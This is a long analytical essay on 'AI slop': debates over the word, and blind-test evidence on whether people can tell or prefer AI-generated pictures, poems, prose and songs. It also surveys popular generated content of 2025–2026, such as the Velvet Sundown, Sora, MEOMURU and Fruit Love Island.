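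They don't claim that every demand is good. Their examples include dictators who generate propaganda and employees who generate documents they don't believe matter. But they also argue that slop may have artistic value that critics can't yet see. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed kitsch, meaning cheap and formulaic popular art, as a parasite on real culture, and singled out Norman Rockwell and the songs of Tin Pan Alley. Rockwell now has his own museum, and people call those songs the Great American Songbook. Scientific American cites an older precedent, the British penny ballads and chapbooks, some of them drivel, that inspired Shakespeare and Coleridge.

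Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* that the joke video isn't slop by Kommers and colleagues' own definition, because the child means something by it and isn't flooding anyone's feed. This objection is mostly right, although Kommers and colleagues do say that slop can be personal as long as people could mass-produce it, and a family resemblance doesn't require every feature. But a private joke is an unusually sympathetic example, and its charm is little reason to think better of the birthday picture.

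Nishal and colleagues point out that the comparison to kitsch would also justify spam and clickbait. Critics were wrong about some low culture, but that doesn't show they are wrong about slop. They add that kitsch gave people something to share and discuss, while a video made for one viewer does not. That is a fair point about personal videos, but it applies less to Shrimp Jesus, which many strangers saw and joked about together.

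Nishal and colleagues mainly object that Kommers and colleagues treat demand as natural, when platforms create much of it by designing feeds to keep people scrolling. *notes on slop* describes something similar in newspapers, whose readers have come to expect so much news that they would miss the thinner columns in the Sunday paper. Manufactured demand is hard to distinguish from ordinary demand, though, because habit and advertising shape people's taste for almost everything. Viewing figures can't show which kind of demand slop meets, and Nishal and colleagues call for interviews and surveys on why people watch it.

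They are more convincing about the harms. The 50 cents is only what the person typing the request pays. It leaves out environmental harm, the greater power of large technology companies, the risk of political manipulation and the effect on the father, who was shown in his underwear without being asked. All of these should be weighed against the benefits, although Nishal and colleagues don't estimate how large they are.

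### The case against the word

Some people would rather drop the term "slop". The art curator Francesco D'Isa finds it misleading because it implies that AI is inherently a worse medium than paint. He argues that most human culture has always been slop, and that the works we remember are the tiny part that survived. He is probably right about the average quality of human culture, but before AI, bad novelists could not put out dozens of new books a day.

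In *Why 'AI Slop' Is an Easy Scapegoat*, the artist Mat Dryhurst (2026) argues that people should put half the energy they spend complaining about slop into imagining other ways to appreciate art. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, made a similar plea, asking people to get beyond arguments about "slop vs sophistication". Microsoft has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells AI tools, and critics of its AI assistant, Copilot, now call the company "Microslop".

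A better objection is that the word is vague. In *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, Belshaw agrees with Manoel Horta Ribeiro that "slop" is "unproductively ambiguous" and that critics should be more specific. Someone who calls a book cover slop may mean that it is ugly, that it copies an illustrator, or that the publisher should have hired one. These complaints need different remedies, and a publisher could fix the first by using a better generator.

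*AI Slop and its Discontents* (2026) argues that the word inherited the structure of a conspiracy theory from "goyslop", with a hidden culprit, a degraded product for the masses and a critic who sees through it. This may explain some of the contempt with which people use the word. However, writers were calling bad reading matter slop in 1897, and the comparison with pig feed is obvious enough that people could have thought of it more than once. The culprits are also real, since page operators do post this material for money.

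Silbey and Hartzog think the word is worth keeping because it helps lawmakers separate harmful output from useful automation. They doubt that disclosure rules will be enough, since readers would still have to find what they want among everything else, even if it were labelled. Their definition would be awkward to enforce because it treats slop as a matter of degree, while regulators generally need a yes or no. It would also be hard to prove that one birthday picture had degraded photography. The damage comes from the volume, so a workable law would probably have to apply to people who post in bulk, or to the platforms that promote and pay them.

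### The work, its making or its delivery

In a poll reported in *What is AI slop?* (Furze, 2026), just over half of the 188 respondents blamed the author for slop, while 8% called it an unavoidable by-product of the technology. The respondents are unlikely to be typical of the public, but their answers were closer to Willison's definition than to Merriam-Webster's.

The copy-editors' results are evidence against treating slop as a property of the work. The copy-editors saw only the text, without knowing who had sent it or how many others had arrived that day, and they barely agreed on which texts were slop.

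In *Toward Slop Materialism*, Pepi instead focuses on how a work is made, arguing that even a mediocre, formulaic painting by the television painter Bob Ross deserves more consideration because a human made it. This reasonably explains why people value human work, and it fits the label experiments. But it is too broad as a definition of slop because it would include the earthquake alert, and it doesn't explain why people complain about Netflix.

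Pereira (2026) says in *From slop to slop* that slop is about volume, not quality, which seems closer to the truth. If a Facebook page took the child's joke video and posted 40 versions a day with other people's fathers, many people who had laughed at the first one would call the rest slop. Each video could be as well made as the original and take as little effort, but the number of videos and who had to scroll past them would be different.

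The word is therefore most useful for describing how AI content reaches people, when its maker also took little care over it. Slop is often low in quality, but a polished picture can still be slop. Many people use the word more loosely, some for any AI-generated picture, and then it expresses little more than dislike. In the narrower sense, nobody can identify slop from a file alone, and a detection tool can at best estimate whether AI made the file.

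## What people prefer when they are not told who made it

When people aren't told who made a work, they often like AI-generated pictures, poems and prose about as much as human work, and sometimes more. They are poor at guessing whether a person or an AI made a work, and they tend to believe that a person made the ones they like best. Most of the evidence comes from blind tests of short, preselected works, so it is better evidence of what generators produce at their best than of the average picture in a feed.

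### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a person had made. People had made 24 of them, from an Italian saint painted around 1435 to recent digital illustrations, and AI had generated the other 26. In all, 11,123 people took the test. The median score was 60%, or 30 pictures out of 50, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*

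Someone who flips a coin for each picture gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5 pictures. A score of 30 is about 1.4 standard deviations above that average, and roughly one coin-flipper in ten does at least as well, so a single score of 30 is weak evidence of skill. The crowd as a whole clearly beat chance. If all 11,123 guessers had flipped coins, their average score would almost certainly have been within about a tenth of a picture of 25, but it was 30.3.

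Some groups did better. People who hated AI art averaged 64%, professional artists 66%, and professional artists who hated AI art 68%. Five people got 49 right, which is practically impossible by luck, though some participants may have read discussions of the test before taking it.

Many people seem to have judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If half the pictures in each style had been made by humans, they would have called about 75% of those in 19th-century styles human, compared with 31% of the digital art. The only Impressionist picture that most of them did not attribute to a person was the only one a person had painted, a village scene by Paul Gauguin. About 60% thought AI had made *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which Ingres painted in 1827. Its Greek lettering looks like gibberish to an English reader, and garbled text was a well-known fault of image generators.

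Alexander also asked participants to choose their favourite picture. The two most popular, a riverside café and a leafy lane, were AI-generated, but the café came first with only about 7% of the votes. AI-generated pictures made up 52% of the test and received 55.6% of the votes, which is a slight preference at most. Excluding the Impressionist pictures, six of the ten most popular were by human artists, including the top two.

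The choice of pictures matters a lot. Alexander rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided DALL-E's familiar look. He also left out human pictures with readable text or complicated poses, which would have been too easy to recognise. Two hobbyists who read the blog supplied 17 of the 26 AI pictures, and one of them made the two top favourites. The human works were also well regarded, so the contest was fair in that respect, but it compared the best of both sides. The participants were volunteers from one blog's readership, who are probably more interested in AI than most people.

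Lantz's *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence* discusses Max Read's objection that the test measured reactions to image files without any context. A Basquiat skull, a version of which sold for $110 million, appeared on the same small screen as everything else. This is a serious problem for drawing conclusions about museums, but it matters less for social media, where people mostly see pictures as small files from strangers.

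### Favourites and their supposed makers

In October 2026 Chen and colleagues published a new analysis of the responses from the 9,152 people who had both named a favourite picture and judged who made it. Of these people, 76.6% thought a human had made their favourite. Among people who preferred a different picture, only 54.6% thought a human had made the same works.

The researchers found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to people in general. The gap was almost the same for AI-generated favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), and it appeared for all 50 pictures. It was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before. It was also as large among people who said they had mainly looked for errors,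 such as extra fingers, as among those who said they had taken good art to be human.

Even so, people can love a picture they think AI made. *Ancient Gate*, a generated picture of a ruined gateway, was the favourite of 327 people, and only 22% of them thought a human had made it. An artist who tried an early version of the test thought it was especially bad and complained to Alexander that its ornaments did not look like anything and its arches trailed off.

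After the test, participants rated their opinion of AI art on artistic grounds, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The table compares those opinions with their choices.

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-generated favourite | Of those, thought a person had made it | Did both, as a share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
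| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% |

People who disliked AI art chose it less often, but when they did choose it, they were more likely to be wrong about who had made it. As a result, between a third and two fifths of each group picked an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made.

The most negative group was also the most accurate overall, at 63.9%. Part of the explanation is that the AI pictures this group chose as favourites also looked human to other people. But when people in both groups chose the same AI picture, those in the most negative group were 8.9 percentage points more likely than those in the most positive group to call it human. Everyone named a favourite after judging all the pictures, so people who loathed AI art may have been reluctant to choose one they had just called AI.

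This doesn't make them hypocrites. Alexander suggests that they may be tired of seeing bad AI pictures in one familiar style, which this test deliberately left out. But a person's stated opinion of AI art evidently doesn't reliably predict what they will choose when they don't know who made it.

### Liking and belief

One possible explanation for the gap is that people form their own belief about who made an unlabeled work, and this belief affects their judgment as a label would. If so, the gap should be widest among those who most dislike AI art. It was, at 24.8 points compared with 16.6 among those most positive about it.

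The influence could also run the other way, with viewers who feel moved by a picture concluding that somebody with something to express must have made it. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference, and it would explain why even people who admire AI art showed a sizeable gap. A few participants gave this reason, including one who wrote "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". But only 1.7% of the written explanations of picture judgements mentioned beauty, soul, creativity or similar merits, so either the inference is uncommon or people rarely notice themselves making it.

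Two other explanations don't require either kind of influence. Viewers may sense an intention behind a picture, rightly or wrongly, which leads them both to like it and to call it human. Or they may want their own answers to be consistent.

In 2018, Chamberlain and colleagues showed 65 people 60 images, half of them computer-generated. They randomly assigned people to guess who or what made the images either before or after rating how attractive they were. In both groups, people gave lower ratings to images they thought were computer-generated. The lower ratings therefore don't depend on asking about the maker first, but in either order, people could have chosen their second answer to be consistent with their first.

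Chen and colleagues propose separating the explanations by changing how much people enjoy a picture without changing the picture. They build on a 1983 finding that people in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, unless someone points out what caused the mood.

Researchers could, for example, show everyone the same picture while pleasant music plays, and remind half of them that the music may be affecting how they feel. The other half would hear an equally distracting remark about something else, because any interruption might change how people look at the picture. If people treat their pleasure as evidence that a person made the picture, the reminder should weaken the link between liking it and believing a person made it. If that belief instead makes people like the picture more, the reminder should make little difference.

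Both could be true, in which case liking and belief would strengthen each other.

### Poems

For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people in the United States to tell real poems from imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Each person read five poems by a well-known poet, such as Chaucer, Sylvia Plath or T. S. Eliot, and five written by the chatbot in that poet's style. The researchers used the first five poems it produced for each poet and did not pick the best. Participants guessed correctly 46.6% of the time.

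With more than 16,000 answers, that result is almost nine standard deviations below 50%, too far to be chance. Readers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. When explaining their answers, they said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, compared with 29 times for the generated poems. The chatbot's poems also rhymed throughout more often (89% against 40%), and readers seem to have taken full rhyme as a sign of a human poet.

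In a second experiment, 230 people rated ten poems without being told who wrote them. They gave the AI-generated poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human ones 4.18. Porter and Machery think casual readers enjoy simple poems more, expect to prefer human poetry, and so take their enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote the poem.

The reanalysis by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. For each extra point people gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, and this held for both kinds of poem. They rated each poem before guessing its author, so the guess is less likely to have influenced the rating. But they knew the study was about authorship, so they may have started guessing while they read.

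Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, objects that the generated poems are bad. That objection is compatible with the results, since about nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. People were choosing easier poems in blind tests long before machines could write them. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the authors' names, and they often dismissed difficult poems and praised mediocre ones.

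Chatbots had also improved quickly by the time of these experiments. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, describes a 2021 study of an older model, GPT-2. Readers failed to recognise its poems as machine-written only when someone had selected the best ones, and they slightly preferred human poems. Porter and Machery did not have to select the best poems from ChatGPT 3.5, which later models have long since surpassed. Tests in which GPT-2 or early image generators failed to convince people are now out of date, and much of the advice about how to spot their work may be too.

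### Prose

In an experiment on fiction and literary nonfiction, trained readers were less favourable to AI writing than casual readers were, until the AI had more training. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same assignment. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

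The researchers report odds ratios, which compare the odds that readers chose the AI passage with the odds that they chose the human one. Because every pair had one winner, an odds ratio of R means that readers chose the AI passage in √R ÷ (1 + √R) of pairs. By that formula, the trained readers preferred the AI's writing in about 27% of pairs and the general readers in about 57%.

The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 authors by training it further on that author's complete works. Trained readers now preferred the AI passages in 58% of quality comparisons, and general readers in 70%. Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that put trained readers off, such as frequent clichés. The detection tool Pangram, which had recognised 97% of the earlier AI passages, caught only 3% of the new ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

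This is strong evidence that a specially trained model can beat skilled writers at short imitations. But imitating Annie Ernaux or Salman Rushdie is an unusual task for a writer, and the writers might have done better in their own voices. The general readers also barely agreed with one another about which passages were better written, so their average preference obscures large differences in taste.

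*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 writers who had learned that they preferred the AI's passages in a blind comparison. Some began to question their standards for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing.

The largest blind reading test of 2026 was a New York Times quiz in March, with five pairs of short passages. More than 86,000 people took it, and they preferred the AI's version 54% of the time, according to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*. The AI was Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than those in the 2025 experiment. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude had read each human passage and written its own version, so the famous authors had already supplied the scene and the ideas. Readers still split evenly over the excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood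 Meridian*. FlowingData (2026) adds that such short passages don't need to stay coherent for long, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read argues that these quizzes don't really measure preference. He thinks readers guess from the style which passage a person wrote, often wrongly, and then prefer that passage because they believe it's human. If so, their taste should change as they learn what AI writing looks like, and they may come to favour clumsier prose because it seems human. Read notes that people on social media are already suspicious of em dashes. His account probably explains some of the results, but it can't explain why many people liked *Ancient Gate* even though they thought AI had made it.

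Read also points out that developers train chatbots partly by asking people to choose the better of two responses. A quiz that shows two passages side by side resembles that training, so it gives the models an advantage they might not have over the length of a whole book.

Some readers can recognise AI writing, especially when they take longer to answer. In an online test described in *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, accuracy rose from 55% among the quickest answers to 75% among the slowest. Players got all ten answers right in 18 of 142 completed rounds. Guessing would produce a perfect round about once in a thousand. The slower readers may also have been more skilled or more interested, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

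### Songs

In November 2025 the French streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people can't tell AI-generated music from human music. The polling company Ipsos had played three tracks, two of them AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which were fully AI-generated. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

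Deezer doesn't define what it meant to fail, as 97% of listeners did, but presumably they failed if they got any of the three tracks wrong. Someone guessing at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time, yet only 3% of listeners did. If listeners judged each track independently and were equally good at all three, they were right about 31% of the time per track, since 0.31³ is about 0.03.

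People who heard no difference should have done better than that by guessing. Listeners may have shared a mistaken idea of what AI music sounds like, much as the poetry readers did. With only three tracks, one misleading song could also account for much of the result. Deezer promotes its own detection tool, so it benefits if people believe they can't identify AI music by ear.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired songs by independent musicians with songs that ordinary people had made with the generator Suno and posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. They asked 308 listeners which song in each pair was AI-generated. Among those who chose one song, 53% were right when the pairs were random, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, 66% were right, and 75% if the songs had lyrics.

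Listeners comparing two similar rock songs can probably concentrate on the voice and the recording because they aren't distracted by a difference in genre. They most often mentioned vocals when explaining their answers, and those who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better. The accuracy percentages exclude answers that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that the listener couldn't tell. If those answers are counted as wrong, listeners were right only about a third of the time.

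How human a song sounds also depends on the generator. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who had no information about the composer thought songs from Suno sounded much more human than songs from Stable Audio, by about 1.4 standard deviations. Figueiredo and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to closely related ones by independent musicians. Those musicians were mostly little known, so the result may not extend to songs people already love.

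### False accusations

On May 12, 2026, a conceptual artist known as SHL0MS posted part of a real Monet painting of water lilies on X and wrote that he had just generated it with AI in the style of Monet. The painting dates from around 1915 and hangs in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich. He asked people to explain in detail what made the picture inferior to a real Monet, and thousands replied. John (2026), in *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people*, quotes complaints that it had no coherent composition and that "It lacks the mess of humanity!" Another critic called it "cluttered slop".

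This label experiment was leading, because SHL0MS had added X's "Made with AI" label and asked only for faults. The figure in the title of Lichtenberg (2026), *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, is the number of views, not the number of people fooled. The article reports that the painter Kendric Tonn called the work "a very credible Monet" and defended its depth. The art historian A. V. Marraccini recognised a late Monet from the brushwork. Still, the replies show how easily people can find evidence of AI in a painting once they expect it.

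Living artists have more to lose than Monet when people mistake their work for AI. In December 2022 moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with more than 20 million members, banned the illustrator Ben Moran for posting a picture they believed was AI-generated. Moran offered to show them the working files. According to Vice, a moderator replied that Moran should find a different style, because nobody would believe the work wasn't AI. In July 2023 the Guardian reported that a photography competition in Sydney had disqualified a picture Suzi Dougherty had taken on her phone of her son with two mannequins, because the judges suspected it was AI-generated.

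False accusations can outnumber correct ones when most of the work is human. In Alexander's test, people correctly called 58% of the AI pictures AI, but they also called 37% of the human pictures AI. If judges did equally well in a competition with 100 AI entries and 900 human ones, they would correctly accuse 58 people and wrongly accuse 333, so about 85% of their accusations would be false. Alexander chose difficult pictures, and judges who can ask for sketches or working files should do much better. But judges who rely on looking alone will probably mistake human work for AI more often when they don't enjoy it, because people are then less inclined to believe that a person made it.

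## 2025 and 2026: generated songs and videos that people enjoy

Blind tests show that people like AI-generated work when they don't know where it came from. But many of the popular hits of 2025 and 2026 were obviously AI-generated, such as the videos of a talking strawberry on a dating show, which millions of people watched. This work clearly has an audience, but the figures that journalists quote for it measure very different things, and some are much weaker evidence than they seem.

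### Ghibli pictures, brainrot and cats

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator. Within days people were turning wedding photos and pets into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures in the first week, in every style. People evidently enjoyed making them, but the figures don't measure whether anyone else wanted to look at them. Critics shared a 2016 clip in which Ghibli's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, calls an AI animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a zombie-like figure that crawled using its head, years before generators like this one existed.

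"Italian brainrot" spread on TikTok in the same months. In the videos, a voice recites mock-Italian nonsense over pictures of creatures such as Tralalero Tralala, a three-legged shark in trainers, and Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. Children learned the names, and people in other countries invented more characters. That autumn, more than 20 million people at a time were playing *Steal a Brainrot*, a Roblox game. The player count is better evidence of affection than a view count because players have to choose the game, although people rather than AI built it and players also enjoy stealing from their friends.

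The cat melodramas are soap operas about a minute long. In one that *Defective, Amplified, Contested* describes, a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring, but a rich white cat with an oddly drawn third leg drives off with his partner. The video had 186.5 million views. TikTok and YouTube's Shorts can count a view as soon as a video starts playing, and one person can account for several views. A total this large means that a platform kept offering the video and that enough people kept watching to make this worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how many watched to the end.

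### Songs without singers

In June 2025 a soft-rock band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify. Tom's Guide's *This artist has 200,000 subs and just scored a Billboard No. 1* lists what made people suspicious: the band had no marketing or social media, its pictures looked AI-generated, and it released two albums that month with the same number of tracks and almost the same running time. In July the band acknowledged on its Spotify page that AI had helped to compose and voice the music. By then it had more than a million monthly listeners, meaning people who had played at least one song in the past 28 days. Many had probably come across the band on a playlist and weren't necessarily fans, but the songs evidently fitted in well enough for people to let them play.

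A chart position can be even weaker evidence that people enjoy a song. "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated country act called Breaking Rust, came out on October 11, 2025, and topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart dated November 8. It took about 3,000 sales, because the chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy. The song also reached the top of Spotify's Viral 50 in the United States and passed seven million streams in about six weeks, according to Fightful. That is a respectable audience, though the biggest country hits can draw several times as many streams in a week. Some of that audience may have been fake. Emoji spam on the act's Instagram page suggests that most of the engagement there came from bots, according to *AI-generated country singer tops Billboard charts for first time*.

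"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, did better on a much harder chart, reaching No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100 in summer 2026. The Hot 100 combines streams, radio play and sales. Fenix and his producer denied that the song was AI-generated. Another producer, Medasin, then showed how easily he could reproduce its vocals with the song generator Treblo, and found Treblo's former name in the filename of an early snippet. Stereogum ran the song through Treblo's own detection tool and got the result "Very likely Treblo", according to its article *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026). Treblo says the tool's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Stereogum's writer thinks the song is terrible, while Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* calls it one of the biggest records of the year. Because Fenix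 insisted that people had made the song, its success is weak evidence of whether listeners knowingly accept AI music.

South Korea had a bigger hit that autumn. "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by a project called MEOMURU, reached No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, the country's largest music streaming platform, on November 13, 2026, and stayed there for more than a week. No earlier AI-assisted song had risen above No. 89, according to Pyo's *AI music tops local chart* (2026). The ballad came out on June 23 with no fan base or television promotion and spread as background music for short videos. It had reached No. 3 by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts as copyright rules struggle* (2026). 快科技's *力压当红K-Pop女团！AI歌曲首次登顶韩国音乐榜* (2026) reports more than 22.9 million plays, with over half the listeners between 30 and 40.

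Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, who have written songs for Korean singers for a decade, made MEOMURU with the generator Suno. They wrote the lyrics, about the gap between childhood hopes and adult life, and corrected the AI voice's unnatural Korean pronunciation. Reports differ on how much Suno did. Pyo credits it with the melody, arrangement and vocals, while The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) mentions only the vocals. Either way, the song is AI-assisted, and its human-written lyrics seem to be a large part of its appeal.

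The music critic Park Hee-a told the newspaper that the song's success means the public can no longer tell AI music from human music, but a chart can't show that. Some listeners knew the vocals were AI because the duo disclosed it in the album description, but others probably didn't because Melon doesn't label the track. The song's long climb does suggest that people kept returning to it after any novelty had worn off, which the figures for the Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust don't establish.

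### Sora and Vibes

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of only generated videos. OpenAI's Sora app let users put themselves into short clips and let others use their likeness. It reached a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT, and was briefly the top free app in Apple's store, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Users also made realistic fakes of living and dead celebrities. OpenAI responded by requiring consent, which in MacRumors' view reduced interest somewhat.

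Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives Sora's monthly downloads as 2.5 million in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. The number of users is a better measure of continued use, because downloads must fall once most interested people have the app. That number reached about one million, soon fell to around 500,000 and never recovered, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. With 500,000 users, the app cost OpenAI about $2 per user per day.

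OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close its Sora video app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to save scarce computing power for other work, including products for businesses. A deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, ended before any money changed hands. The app shut down on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the date other companies' software would lose access to Sora.

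Expense was a large part of the reason, so the closure doesn't show that people disliked generated video. Judging by the user numbers, many people enjoyed putting themselves into a few clips, but far fewer wanted to keep coming back.

The evidence on Meta's feed, Vibes, is thinner. Vibes launched inside the Meta AI app, and *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the app had 2.7 million daily users on October 17, 2025, including those who opened it only for its chatbot. Meta was testing a separate Vibes app by February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). AppGoblin's *Vibes* estimates that the Android version has had 1.4 million installations but has only 136,000 monthly users, about one for every ten installations. This is a rough outside estimate that leaves out iPhones, but it looks a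 lot like what happened to Sora.

### Fruit Love Island

The most popular generated series of 2026 was "Fruit Love Island", a TikTok parody of the dating show *Love Island* with contestants such as Strawberina and Bananito. An anonymous account called Ai Cinema began it on March 13 and gained 3.1 million followers in nine days. The series grew out of earlier generated videos about unfaithful fruit. One of them, in which a strawberry and an eggplant have a baby, reached over 26 million views, according to Daily Dot's *AI slop videos of cheating fruit are taking over TikTok*.

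C21Media's *Fruit Love Island takes social media by storm* reports more than 300 million views across 22 episodes, or about 14 million per episode. Since a regular viewer adds a view for every episode, the audience could have been as small as 14 million people. Ada Derana's *AI-generated ‘Fruit Love Island’ takes TikTok by storm* (2026) compares the most popular episode's 39 million views with the 166 million people the Eurovision Song Contest says it reached in 2025. The comparison favors the series, because a view of a clip lasting a few minutes is not equivalent to a person watching an evening of television.

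The viewers' behavior is more convincing evidence that they enjoyed the show than the view count is. They voted on the plot through an online form and made recaps, fan accounts and parodies, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated dating show pulls 10 million views per episode on TikTok*. They did this even though the characters' lips were visibly out of sync with their voices.

The series also attracted a lot of hostility. Cripps reports in *TikTok Series 'Fruit Love Island' Reveals AI Risk After 300M Views* that twelve episodes disappeared from TikTok and that the creator stopped production on March 28, complaining of hate and no revenue. The Star's *AI-generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm* (2026) reports a finale on April 1 in which the creator thanked viewers and said it had been fun. Other producers have made a steadier business of such serials, which Patton (2026) describes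 in *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real* as commercially viable when people help with the production.

### Pets and monsters in China

In autumn 2026 Chinese viewers were watching generated cats cook, fish and run street stalls. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, videos with the hashtag "AI pets" have more than 3.1 billion views, according to Xinhua's *Viral AI-generated pets win hearts, revenue for Chinese creators* (2026). More than 160,000 people have contributed, so the average is only about 19,000 views per contributor.

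A few creators do far better. One, who goes by Maoziqi, has 92 million views on the video site Bilibili from 92 clips about an orange cat and a white one. The clips get about seven likes per hundred views, and he states in his profile that they are AI-generated, so viewers could have known. He used to work in real estate planning and now makes videos full-time. His first few clips starred only the orange cat and drew little attention. They drew more after he added the white cat and more conflict. He often needs more than ten attempts to refine one segment. The creator of another popular cat, Yunmi, is an illustrator who turned to AI video after demand for her drawings fell as AI spread.

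A longer work had already done well on Bilibili that August. *Yaoyi Bu: Wen Cangsheng* is a 26-minute animated film about a historian who investigates monsters, finds that they are ordinary people fleeing famine and forced labour, and records them as monsters to save their lives. The film topped the site's overall ranking and passed 14.5 million views. In *AI-generated Chinese short film goes viral by turning monsters into a story*, Jiang (2026) writes that viewers first discussed what AI could do and then what the story meant. The Chinese state owns both the Global Times, Jiang's newspaper, and Xinhua, and is keen to promote the country's AI industry. The two outlets may therefore have made the reception sound warmer than it was, although few people would leave a historical allegory of this length running by accident.

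Russian social networks had a similar wave in October. BFM.ru's *ИИ-видео вновь заполонили соцсети* found that the new videos, which included historical events and scripted stories, were somewhat more serious than earlier ones and were drawing millions of views from a mostly young audience. Popular videos still draw complaints. In *Viral AI animation sparks controversy over familiar character design*, Fear (2026) reports that people criticized an animation that went viral on X in September because its character design seemed familiar.

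### What Reddit users call good slop

Most of what is known about why people enjoy this material comes from creators and journalists. *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, published in October 2026 by Zhixin Li and Jaime Banks of Syracuse University, is based instead on what ordinary users wrote. Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, including those for YouTube and Instagram and one devoted to AI slop on Facebook. Every item contained "AI slop" or a variant such as "aislop". Li sorted the ideas in them into themes, which Banks then reviewed. One item could belong to several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

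| Theme | Items | Share of 516 | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | 59% | Fused bodies, cruelty to animals, senseless plots, false claims |
| Overreach by algorithms | 110 | 21% | Repetitive feeds, useless "not interested" buttons |
| Resistance by users | 103 | 20% | Blaming creators, blocking, cancelling subscriptions |
| Entertainment | 80 | 16% | Enjoyment, nostalgia for the older internet |

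The entertainment theme includes 68 items, or 13% of the total, that express enjoyment. The other 12 are nostalgic, and mostly express regret about what AI has done to YouTube. The 13% is a poor estimate of how many viewers enjoy generated videos, because Li and Banks searched for an insult, and someone who likes a cat video has no reason to type it. Finding any enjoyment in such a sample is more informative than the exact share. One person did the original coding, and another might have categorized the items differently.

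Fans separate good AI work from slop in two ways. Some add a compliment to the word, as one did in calling a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank high-quality slop. Others say that slop means bad content, so whatever they enjoy can't be slop. People who make such videos also argue that calling a work slop because it includes AI material ignores the hours they put into the rest. None of these users proposes a standard that others could apply. They mostly decide whether they like a video and then choose the word.

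Data collection ended on October 7, 2025, a week after OpenAI released the model behind the Sora app, so the study covers the cats but not "Fruit Love Island", "Rubberz" or MEOMURU. Complaints about melted faces may have become less common since then as the generators improved.

### The pleasures on offer

Absurd humour is the most obvious attraction. A video of a shark in trainers is funny partly because nobody would have spent a week animating it. Mistakes that would ruin a serious film can add to the joke. One Reddit user's favourite kind of slop was disaster videos in which people fall from a thrill ride on a cliff.

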